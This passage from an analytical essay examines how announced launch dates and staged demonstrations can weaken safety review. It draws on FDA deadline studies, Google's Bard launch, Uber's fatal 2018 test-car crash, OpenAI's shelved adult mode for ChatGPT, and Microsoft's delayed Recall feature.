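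A later study by FDA staff, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), reached a similar conclusion after following 219 drugs that companies had submitted from late 1997 onward. According to Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, how close to its deadline the FDA approved a drug did not predict later warnings or withdrawals. Drugs that already carried a black-box warning at approval were nearly four times as likely to receive another. The 2012 study's main analysis did not account for those earlier warnings, which may be one of the differences Schick and colleagues had in mind.

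But 219 drugs, of which only 11 were withdrawn, are too few to rule out a real effect. If about 28% of the drugs were approved near a deadline, as in Carpenter's corrected sample, chance alone would put about three of the 11 withdrawals in that group. If a deadline doubled the odds of withdrawal, the expected number would rise only to about five.

There is solid evidence that deadlines cause FDA decisions to bunch together, but the evidence that this harmed patients is suggestive at best, and the original odds ratio of 5.5 is not an established fact. Drugs with troubling data may also take longer to review, in which case the FDA would have approved riskier drugs close to their deadlines even if its reviewers had never hurried.

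### Dates that nobody outside has set

Drug regulators also seem to rush when no law requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators approved nearly 19% of all drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. They also approved more at the end of each month and just before major holidays. American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving and Asian ones in the week before Lunar New Year, but not the other way around.

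None of these countries seems to officially judge its regulators by how much they approve in a calendar year. Cohen and colleagues think the reviewers wanted to finish pending reviews before a break.

In both the United States and Europe, drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of harmful effects than comparable drugs approved at other times, though the American estimate is less certain. Drugs approved at the end of a month also had more reports of harm, by a similar margin in the United States and a smaller one in Europe. In years when regulators left an unusually large share of their approvals until December, the December drugs had even more reports of harm.

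The researchers found no sign in the American data that companies timed their riskiest applications for a busy December. Drugs that regulators approved in December had more problems, but drugs due for a decision that month did not. December's drugs were also no more novel than others, which makes it less likely that regulators were saving their hardest cases for last.

Reports of harm are an imperfect measure because widely used drugs collect more of them. Cohen and colleagues still found the difference in the American data after adjusting for how widely each drug was used. The FDA responded that December approvals had been much more common before 1992 and that it had spread them out since, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*. The doubling in that headline is far larger than the 20% in the 2020 paper. If the FDA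 is right, a legal deadline may have replaced the December rush with a rush to meet it.

For AI companies, the December effect supports the idea that a private target can cause much of the harm even without a public announcement, since nobody had told patients that a drug would arrive by New Year's Eve. OpenAI's party invitation before GPT-4o's launch is an example of this kind of pressure, which comes more from colleagues and deadlines than from customers.

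### How a marketing date differs from a legal deadline

The FDA can't choose its deadline for each drug. The clock starts when the application arrives, however difficult the drug is to review. An AI company picks its own launch date and can wait until a product is nearly ready before announcing one. A company that waits would therefore have less trouble with its launch dates than the FDA has with its deadlines. But companies don't always wait. Apple, for example, announced new Siri features before they were ready.

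The penalties for missing a deadline also differ. If the FDA missed too many, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff. A company that misses an announced date might pay as much as Apple did, or it might only be mocked online for a few days.

In other ways, a launch date could be more dangerous than an FDA deadline. The FDA can meet its deadline by turning a drug down or sending it back to the company for more work. An AI company can meet its launch date only by releasing the product, so the date always adds pressure to release. The FDA also earns nothing from the drugs it approves, while the executive who decides on an AI launch usually wants the product to succeed.

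A drug company has normally finished its main trials before the FDA's review period begins, so the deadline limits how long reviewers can spend on evidence that already exists. When an AI company's development runs late, a fixed launch date shortens the tests themselves, so reviewers have less evidence and less time to read it.

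## Demonstrations staged in a hurry: Google's Bard and Uber's test cars

A demonstration has to work only once, in front of people the company wants to impress, while a launched product has to work for many people over many months. The company usually chooses the questions or the route, and the audience sees only what goes wrong during the half hour they are watching.

A demonstration gives staff a reason to remove the failures that an audience is likely to see, even if other failures become worse. Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard for no reason once every 10 miles on average, and needs to brake hard once every 10,000 miles. On a 10-mile ride, a passenger has a 63% chance of feeling at least one pointless jolt and a 0.1% chance of meeting a real emergency. If engineers turn off hard braking, the ride will almost certainly go well. But if they leave it off while a fleet of test cars drives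 a million miles, the cars will meet about 100 emergencies in which only the person at the wheel can brake hard.

Staff can also rehearse, pick easy examples or show a video, as the pension fund suing Apple says the company did with Siri in 2024. This may mislead the audience, but it does not change the product. A successful demonstration also does not have to lead to an early release. OpenAI postponed GPT-4o's voice mode after showing it on stage.

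### The Bard announcement

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had done much of the research behind such systems but had no similar product for consumers. On February 6, 2023, Google announced a chatbot called Bard, a day before OpenAI's partner Microsoft was due to present a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot. Google said selected outsiders would start testing Bard immediately and the public would get it in the coming weeks.

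Google's promotional material showed Bard answering a question about discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope. Bard wrote that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but another telescope had done that in 2004. News of the mistake spread on February 8, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

The mistake may not explain the whole loss. Investors had just seen Microsoft present a serious threat to Google's search business, and Google's event in Paris that day disappointed many viewers. Still, the mistake was easy to check, and it suggested that Google had hurried.

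Bard's false claim about a telescope was unlikely to harm anyone who believed it. Google employees found much more dangerous answers, but investors didn't know about those and so couldn't react to them.

### The overruled risk evaluation

In April 2023 Bloomberg published an investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former Google workers. Insurance Journal carried it in full as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google had asked employees to test Bard shortly before its public release in March. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving could well get someone killed.

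In February an employee had written in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

Google also had a team responsible for upholding its published AI principles. In March, some of the team's members warned in a risk evaluation that Bard could do harm and wasn't ready for release. Bloomberg's sources said the team's manager, Jen Gennai, overruled the warning. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards, at first only to people in the United States and Britain who had joined a waiting list.

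Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

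The two accounts agree that the reviewers were overruled but differ on who overruled them. In Gennai's version, the process resembled OpenAI's, in which safety staff advise and executives decide. Google's reviewers may have had even less influence in general, since two employees said that ethics reviews were voluntary for most products.

### Competition and the promise to release Bard

Google had lowered its standards before it announced Bard. By December 2022 its leaders had declared a competitive "code red" and, according to employees, had decided that the public might forgive flaws in products it called experiments. That month Gennai told her team that some compromises might be necessary. Products would still need a perfect score in areas such as child safety, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, the company's term for reducing bias.

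Competition explains the change much better than the announcement, which came about two months later and so can't have caused it. Employees said that before ChatGPT, Google had held back its chatbot technology partly out of caution. SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) likewise describes Google as seeming to lag behind ChatGPT and then Bing.

The announcement might still have made the March evaluation easier to overrule. Google had told the public to expect Bard within weeks, and released it about six weeks later. After the embarrassment in February, its executives had a reason to prove quickly that they had a working product, but also a reason to wait, because another mistake would have been even more embarrassing. None of the leaders who approved the release is on record as citing the February promise, and the standards they had adopted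 in December suggest they might well have approved the release without it.

### What investigators found about Uber's crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

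The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier movements each time it switched. Uber also had not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system therefore failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

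The car's driving system detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, so that it could check that the danger was real and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car maneuver violently for no reason. After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision entirely. It couldn't, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

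Volvo's emergency braking was off because Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But a British research group's test with a crash dummy also found that a standard model would avoid the collision or slow down significantly.

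That left the operator as the main safeguard. Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, after a new tablet made note-taking easier. Uber said this allowed it to put more test cars on the road. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving. A camera inside the car recorded this, but supervisors rarely reviewed such videos.

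The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to guard against their complacency, and it traced all of these failures to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The board also cited Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as factors.

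When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second person back in each car and removed the one-second delay. It had also changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45. Uber was evidently able to put these safeguards in place, at least at lower speeds, once it made them a priority.

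### What the press reported about the chief executive's ride

The account of a plan to impress Uber's chief executive comes from journalists, who relied mostly on anonymous employees and internal documents. The board's report does not mention such a plan.

Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in August 2017 and considered closing the self-driving program. He decided to keep it and planned to take a test ride in April 2018, which employees saw as a chance to show progress, according to a *New York Times* report summarized in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* (Matousek). But *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) notes that Uber's cars were struggling to go 13 miles before a driver had to intervene, while Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, reported an average of nearly 5,600. The different roads the two companies drove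 on could hardly explain a gap of more than 400 times.

In November 2018, Business Insider published an investigation based on accounts from seven current and former employees. They said the unit's leaders feared that Khosrowshahi might still cancel the program, and that staff talked about "Dara's ride". In November 2017, a member of the product team had sent a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* connects this limit with Khosrowshahi's ride, but Business Insider reported that the limit was for a separate public demonstration at the end of the year.

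Two days after that document, several engineers wrote that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply on its own. They explained that sudden maneuvers could be dangerous if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

It is uncertain whether they did this for the demonstrations. A shorter Business Insider article says they did it partly to impress Khosrowshahi, while the main investigation says only that this may have been part of the motive. The timing is suspicious, but the engineers could easily have been discussing the change for longer than two days. In the board's preliminary report, quoted by Torque News, Uber said it had disabled emergency braking "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". That explanation fits either motive, because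 braking hard for a shadow endangers the driver behind and makes the ride unpleasant.

The *Times* linked the switch to one operator to a push to start a commercial service as soon as possible, so the switch probably had little to do with the ride. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, reports that Uber planned to start the service in Arizona by December 2018. Employees warned managers that a person working alone might lose concentration. Uber replied that it had made the change slowly and that the second person had been there to collect feedback, not to keep the car safe.

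*Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) describes another warning, sent five days before the crash. Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed executives and lawyers that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that some operators seemed poorly trained. The board found only 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, and another vehicle had hit Uber's in 33 of them. Miller may also have been counting minor damage and damage outside self-driving mode. Executives had only five days to act on his email, so the crash doesn't show that the planned ride led them to ignore him.

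Khosrowshahi canceled his April visit, and Uber said the cancellation was unrelated to the crash. After Business Insider published its investigation, he told employees several times that "we have screwed up", according to its article *'We have screwed up'*.

### How the two cases compare

| | Google's Bard | Uber's test cars |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The public and investors | The new chief executive, with a public demonstration to follow |
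| Who set the date | Google, one day before Microsoft's event | Uber, for about April 2018 |
| Who objected | Employees who tested Bard and the risk reviewers | Employees worried about lone operators, and a testing manager |
| What staff changed for the show | No known change to Bard | Possibly the limits on hard braking |
| What harm followed | A large fall in market value, but no injury in Bloomberg's account | A death during routine testing, before the planned ride |

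Neither case shows a public demonstration causing a company to override its safety staff. Google overruled an objection after making a public promise, but competition had already led it to relax its standards. Uber may have made its cars more dangerous to impress people, but it wanted to impress its own chief executive first.

The Uber case suggests how preparing for a demonstration could harm people who never see it. The rest of Uber's Volvo test fleet ran the same software as the car that killed Herzberg. If engineers had softened the braking only in the car Khosrowshahi was going to ride in, and only for that trip, few other people would have faced extra risk. An AI company could make a similar mistake by training a chatbot to sound more confident for a presentation and then releasing that version.

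A demonstration for an internal audience can also mislead the executives who oversee the product. Khosrowshahi had the power to end the program, and a carefully smoothed ride would have given him a false idea of how well the cars worked. While an executive who has already announced a product may feel unable to delay it despite knowing its faults, one who has seen only a polished demonstration may not know about the faults and may announce a launch date because the demonstration went well.

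## Objections raised after the announcement: OpenAI's adult mode

Google's risk reviewers warned about Bard in March 2023, a month after the company had promised it to the public. They could still argue that the chatbot wasn't ready, but it was late to argue against releasing one at all.

After a company announces a feature, its managers are more likely to ask advisers how to release it instead of whether to build it, because customers already expect it.

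Suppose the chief executive consults a panel of doctors about the health feature in September, before announcing it. One doctor thinks a chatbot should never advise people on doses. If the others agree, the company can drop the idea and nobody outside will know. If it waits until November, after the announcement, the company will probably tell the same doctor that the feature arrives in December and ask for help with its warnings. She can still say the feature shouldn't exist, but the company could follow that advice only by withdrawing a promise. She may decide to work on the warnings instead, since the company might use those.

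In October 2025 OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would write erotica for adults. Its advisers objected both to faults that engineers could fix and to the product itself. The announcement matters less for fixable faults, because a tester who finds a weak age check can ask for a better one before or after it. But no improvement would satisfy an adviser who objects to the product itself.

### Why employees withhold bad news

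Some objections never reach the people who decide whether to launch. Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect, and Mark Keil of Georgia State University has studied it extensively in software projects.

In *Blowing the Whistle*, Keil (1998) interviewed 42 auditors of companies' information systems, drawn from 75 who had volunteered for a follow-up to an earlier survey. Each chose one project to discuss for 30 to 60 minutes, and Keil stopped recruiting when new interviews no longer added anything. He asked roughly 30 of the auditors whether anyone had blown the whistle on the project and what encouraged or discouraged whistleblowing.

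Many were unwilling to speak up, although information systems auditors in an earlier survey had mostly agreed that reporting runaway projects was part of their role. One said that telling an executive vice president to end a project he had championed for years would "probably be career suicide". Another had blown the whistle once before and ended up unemployed.

Auditors who did speak up often found that senior managers ignored them, which Keil calls the deaf effect. One kept sending reports up the hierarchy until the managers took the auditor to lunch, offered their thanks and said they needed no more help. Another had never seen a company stop a computer system because of an internal audit report.

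There were exceptions. One audit manager took a dangerous project to the board, which canceled it. In several other cases, an outside auditor or consultant raised the alarm. Auditors said banks listened to them more than other companies did, partly because banks had large audit departments.

The interviews can't show how common any of this was, because the auditors were volunteers and Keil doesn't count how many gave each answer. The bad news was also mostly about wasted money, and employees might be braver when they think a product could hurt someone.

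*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, a later MIT Sloan Management Review article by Keil and three colleagues, drew on 14 studies and found that employees tend to put a positive spin on what they tell senior managers, and that executives often ignore the bad news they do get. It opens with HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, which had a public launch date of October 1, 2013. Consultants gave a clear warning in late March, and some senior White House officials heard about it in April. Yet according to some lawmakers, Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track. The site worked badly for weeks after it opened.

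Iacovou, one of the co-authors, told Carrier Management (2014) that executives who don't take warnings seriously risk "creating a climate of silence". If employees at an AI company see it stick to a public promise despite a serious objection, they may not bother to raise another.

A deadline can also encourage staff to report problems. *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008) describes a laboratory experiment that varied how urgent the situation was and whether an outside supplier was to blame for the problem. Urgency affected people's willingness to report only indirectly, but the paper concludes that managers might hear more bad news if they stressed how little time remained to fix defects before delivery. An announced date gives staff a similar reason to speak up, but it works best for faults they can fix by then. Someone who reports a fault to get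 it fixed by December has already accepted a December launch.

### From Altman's post to the indefinite delay

OpenAI considered allowing erotica for well over a year before promising to do so. In May 2024 it published a document saying it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such material "in age-appropriate contexts", according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024). Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, said this did not mean OpenAI was then trying to create AI pornography. According to *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Altman said on a podcast in August 2025 that he was proud the company had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. He added that OpenAI was sometimes tempted by features that would increase growth or revenue.

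On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman promised on X that in December OpenAI would "allow even more, like erotica for verified adults" (Butts, *OpenAI's ChatGPT will soon allow 'erotica' for adults in major policy shift*).

The same day, OpenAI introduced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on users' well-being. They included psychologists and specialists in how technology affects young people. OpenAI had said six weeks earlier, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that the council would advise on its "product, research, and policy decisions" but that the company remained accountable for its choices. The council could not block a launch, unlike the board committee that oversees safety.

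OpenAI could have asked the council about erotica before Altman's post. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members had met in person the week before, and the company had consulted many of them informally earlier in the year. The document's account of the first meeting doesn't mention erotica, and its examples of the members' work concern how to carry out decisions OpenAI had already made, such as which parental controls to build first and how to word a message to a worried parent.

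Altman hadn't told employees the post was coming, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Some were frustrated, especially because OpenAI had introduced the council only hours earlier. The next day, in a post reproduced by TechSpot, Altman wrote that the remark about erotica had attracted much more attention than he expected and that he had meant it as "just one example" of giving adults more freedom. He didn't withdraw the remark, but compared the policy to R-rated films and said OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

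OpenAI did not release adult mode in December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told reporters that month that it would arrive in the first quarter of 2026 and that the company first wanted to get better at predicting users' ages, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*. OpenAI began rolling out its age prediction system on January 20.

Also in January, OpenAI briefed the council on the project. It had already told the members that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns. They still opposed the plan unanimously, so the announcement did not stop advisers from saying that the product shouldn't exist. The problem was closer to Keil's deaf effect, since OpenAI heard the objection and carried on.

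In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode again, this time without a new date. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* quotes a spokesperson who said the company still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time". Engineers were working on higher priorities, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent. In mid-March, according to Futurism, the *Journal* reported that OpenAI still hoped to launch adult mode in about a month.

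The *Financial Times* reported on March 25 that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed this on March 26, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP story in The Star. The company said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding anything about the product. The feature still had no release date in September 2026, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

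OpenAI gradually weakened its commitment to adult mode, first promising a release in a specific month, then in a specific quarter, then at an unspecified later time, and finally promising only research. A company that does this never has to announce one large broken promise, and people still waiting may hardly notice the final change.

### What the advisers and staff objected to

The council's members thought erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in an unhealthy way. They also expected minors to find ways around any restrictions. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", and mentioned users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

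OpenAI's employees had raised related concerns that some users might use the feature compulsively, move toward increasingly extreme material, or let it replace their friendships and romantic relationships.

When OpenAI delayed the launch in December, it cited age prediction, which it could improve without giving up the feature. But a better age check would not address dependence among adults. OpenAI did not publicly cite emotional attachment as a reason until it shelved the project in March. By then, the advisers had been asking it to reconsider for at least two months.

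One argument for adult mode is that adults already read erotica, and a company that refuses to write any is deciding for them. The council was also forecasting the effects of a product that nobody had used, so OpenAI could reasonably say it needed better evidence. People also form attachments to chatbots without explicit content. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a 2025 survey of 1,012 American adults in which nearly one in three said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. That figure seems very high, and it comes from a counseling company. If it is even roughly right, refusing to write erotica won't prevent dependence, but adding erotica could affect many people who are already attached.

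OpenAI planned to limit the feature to text, with no erotic images, voice or video, and a spokesperson described the result as smut, not pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The limit would have prevented some abuses, such as fake sexual images of real people, but done much less about dependence, which people can develop through text alone. It is unclear whether the advisers had any influence on this decision, since Jang had already ruled out sexual deepfakes in 2024.

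### What a 12% error rate would mean

OpenAI's age prediction system guesses from a person's behavior whether they are under 18. At one point it misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to the *Journal*. About 100 million minors were using ChatGPT every week, so at that error rate about 12 million could have opened adult mode.

This calculation rests on several assumptions:

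- It applies the error rate to every minor. But ChatGPT automatically protects users who say they are under 18 when they sign up, as Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, notes. If half of the minors had given their real age, the system would have had to catch only the other 50 million, and would have missed 6 million. On the other hand, teenagers who lie about their age may also write more like adults, which would push the error rate up.
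- It assumes that nothing else would have stood in the way. Altman had promised erotica for "verified" adults. If that had meant showing an identity document, many fewer minors would have got through.
- It counts minors who could have used the feature, and many of them would never have tried. If one in ten did, that would be 1.2 million.
- It assumes that the system didn't improve. The 12% figure describes its performance at one time, and OpenAI might have reduced it before launch.

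A 1% error rate would still have let through a million minors under the first calculation, so OpenAI would have needed a very accurate system or a second check.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10%, which it explains as roughly one in ten users. If that means one in ten minors, the total falls to 10 million. If it means one in ten of all users, it would be over 90 million people, because ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by late February. We could then infer little about minors, since the errors could mostly be adults whom the system took for teenagers.

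If OpenAI treated more users of uncertain age as minors, fewer teenagers would get access but more adults would lose it. According to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), these adults can regain access by sending a selfie to an identity verification service. A teenager mistaken for an adult has no reason to report the error.

OpenAI told the *Journal* that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Both statements can be true, but a standard good enough for filtering violent stories might not be good enough for erotica.

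OpenAI's protections for teenagers were still in question months later. In October 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that its guardrails didn't work as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Guardrails are a different problem from guessing someone's age, but the finding somewhat supports the advisers' doubts about how well OpenAI could protect minors.

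### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team writes rules and safeguards for the use of its products. She had been on leave. According to the *Journal*'s sources, she had told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. She also thought that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to block child-exploitation content or to keep adult material away from teenagers.

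OpenAI said it fired Beiermeister for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her work and denied firing her over any concern she had raised at the company. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reports both denials.

The public record doesn't show who is right. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but several employees opposed adult mode, so OpenAI might have fired one of them for an unrelated reason. Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, hints that the allegation was connected to a mentoring program for women that Beiermeister had started. That is speculation, and even if true, it wouldn't show that adult mode played a part in the firing.

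The dismissal could have discouraged other employees from objecting even if it had no connection with adult mode. Several of the auditors Keil interviewed kept quiet because they feared for their jobs, and someone at OpenAI who merely suspected a connection might have become more careful about speaking up. But some employees evidently kept questioning the project, or at least talked to journalists about it.

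### What stopped the feature

The reports in March gave at least six reasons for shelving adult mode: the council's opposition, employees' doubts, investors' doubts, lawsuits, technical problems and more important work. Most of the coverage relies on the same *Financial Times* report, so the number of outlets repeating a reason is weak evidence of how much it mattered.

OpenAI's stated reason, the need for research on emotional attachment, matches the council's main objection. But the council had raised that objection by the end of January, and in mid-March OpenAI was reportedly still planning to launch. The advisers may have helped slow the project, but their opposition alone evidently wasn't enough to end it.

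Some employees asked whether erotica had anything to do with OpenAI's mission of making AI that benefits humanity. They may have had more influence than the council, because OpenAI needed them to build the feature. *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, from heise online, describes resistance inside the company and criticism from investors as decisive.

The investors' argument was mostly commercial. Two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that some investors didn't see why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Altman had reportedly suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, so the investors were disputing one of the main reasons for the feature. This may well have been the strongest of the six objections, because an executive can answer a safety objection by pointing to expected revenue but can't use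 that answer with investors who don't expect much.

OpenAI was facing at least eight legal claims that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it listed them among the top risks to its business in a document disclosed to investors that same week. The US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how chatbots affect children. If a user had died after months of erotic conversations, the family's lawyers could have told a court that OpenAI's own advisers had warned this could happen. The council's warning may therefore have made launching legally riskier for OpenAI, particularly once the *Journal* had published it.

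OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When the engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also wrote scenes involving incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. The engineers also struggled to block scenes of sexual abuse while allowing other erotica. OpenAI may not have had a version it could release in March, in which case the delay was partly about reliability, as it was with Apple's Siri.

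OpenAI was also cutting other projects. It shut down its video app Sora that week and turned toward a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with tools for work. Sriram, reporting for Reuters, writes that OpenAI shelved adult mode to focus on its core products. Adult mode was late, hard to build and unpopular with OpenAI's own staff, so it would have been a likely candidate for cutting even if no adviser had objected.

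Advisers and employees had identified the danger months earlier, but OpenAI most likely acted on it only when the feature no longer looked worth the trouble for business reasons. This is a guess, since the decision was made privately. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* mentions internal discussions about scrapping the project entirely, and a record of those might support a different explanation.

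### How much difference the announcement made

OpenAI kept the plan for a little over five months after Altman's post. For the last two or three of those months, it did so against the unanimous advice of its own council.

Part of that persistence probably had nothing to do with the announcement. OpenAI had been interested in erotica since 2024, and Altman seems to have supported allowing it both on principle and for the revenue. Competition may have added to the pressure, because sexual content had attracted users to AI tools since 2022 (Fortune, 2025). Leaders with those views might have kept an unannounced project going just as long.

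But the announcement must have made it more awkward for OpenAI to drop adult mode. If Altman had said nothing, the company could have abandoned the idea after the January meeting without any explanation. Because he had promised erotica in public and defended it against critics the next day, dropping it would have meant admitting that they had a point. In March, OpenAI's spokespeople were still repeating his phrase about treating adults like adults. None of the company's leaders is on record citing the promise as a reason to continue, so it's uncertain how much the announcement mattered. It probably helped keep the plan going, though it clearly wasn't enough to get the feature released.

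Adult mode was also an easy promise to break. Nobody had bought a phone to get it, subscribers could still use everything else in ChatGPT, and the investors who might have punished a delay had doubts about the product. The case shows that companies don't always release what they announce, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen with a product that investors were eager to see. Even with so little to lose, OpenAI took more than two months after its first missed date to decide to stop.

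## Announced AI features that were delayed or withdrawn

OpenAI had little to lose by dropping adult mode, but Microsoft had more at stake with Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots so that users can search for things they have seen. In 2024, Microsoft announced a launch date for Recall and took orders for computers built around it, then missed the date because of security problems. Recall is therefore the clearest counterexample to the strong form of the claim, that companies launch on the announced date regardless of such problems.

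### How Microsoft came to promise Recall

In April 2024 a US government review board blamed a "cascade" of errors at Microsoft for letting Chinese hackers into email accounts at 22 organizations, including some federal agencies, according to TechTarget's *Congress grills Microsoft president over security failures*. On May 3, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the board's findings in *Prioritizing security above all else* (2024) and told employees to put security first. He accepted that this would sometimes mean putting security above "releasing new features", as quoted in CRN's *Nadella To Microsoft*.

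Seventeen days later, Microsoft presented a new line of Windows computers. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* shows that the company began taking orders that day, at prices from $999, and that computers from Microsoft and six other manufacturers would go on sale on June 18. A preview of Recall would arrive the same day. Microsoft intended Recall to be the computers' signature feature, according to Axios' *Microsoft makes delayed AI Recall feature available* (2025).

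According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2024), Recall received little or no testing outside Microsoft before the announcement because the company wanted a surprise on launch day. A planned announcement can therefore weaken testing even before it is made. Secrecy kept out the security researchers most likely to find a fault, and they saw the design only after Microsoft had set a launch date.

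### The objections and the withdrawal

Less than two weeks after Microsoft announced Recall, the researcher Kevin Beaumont found a security weakness in it. Recall took a screenshot every few seconds, extracted the text and stored it in a database on the user's computer. As Willison (2024) pointed out, this let malware target a single file full of valuable information. Beaumont tested this with an ordinary data-stealing program. Microsoft's security software detected the program but reacted too slowly to prevent the theft.

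Microsoft first tried to fix Recall without moving the release date. On June 7, 11 days before that date, it said that Recall would stay off unless users turned it on, and that they would have to confirm their identity before searching their history. It also promised stronger encryption.

On June 13, five days before Recall was due to launch, Microsoft dropped the date and said it would release the feature first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members test unfinished software, "in the coming weeks". Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) records both decisions and gives quality and security as the reasons for starting with Insiders.

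A few hours earlier, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had testified at a congressional hearing about the company's security failures. When Recall came up, he said "we have the time to do this right", although the launch was only days away. TechTarget asked Microsoft whether the hearing was related to the delay but had received no answer when it published its story. Even without the hearing, Microsoft had an unusually strong reason to avoid another security scandal that summer. In the earlier calculation, H, the company's own loss if the product does harm, would therefore be high.

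The memo of May 3 may also have made it easier for Microsoft to break its promise to release Recall on June 18. Schelling thought that people who back down need a persuasive excuse, and Microsoft already had one, because it had also publicly promised to put security first and by June it could not keep both promises. Its statement on the delay refers to the May 3 commitment. But that commitment had not stopped Microsoft from announcing Recall with the fault that Beaumont found, so it seems to have mattered only after outsiders exposed the problem.

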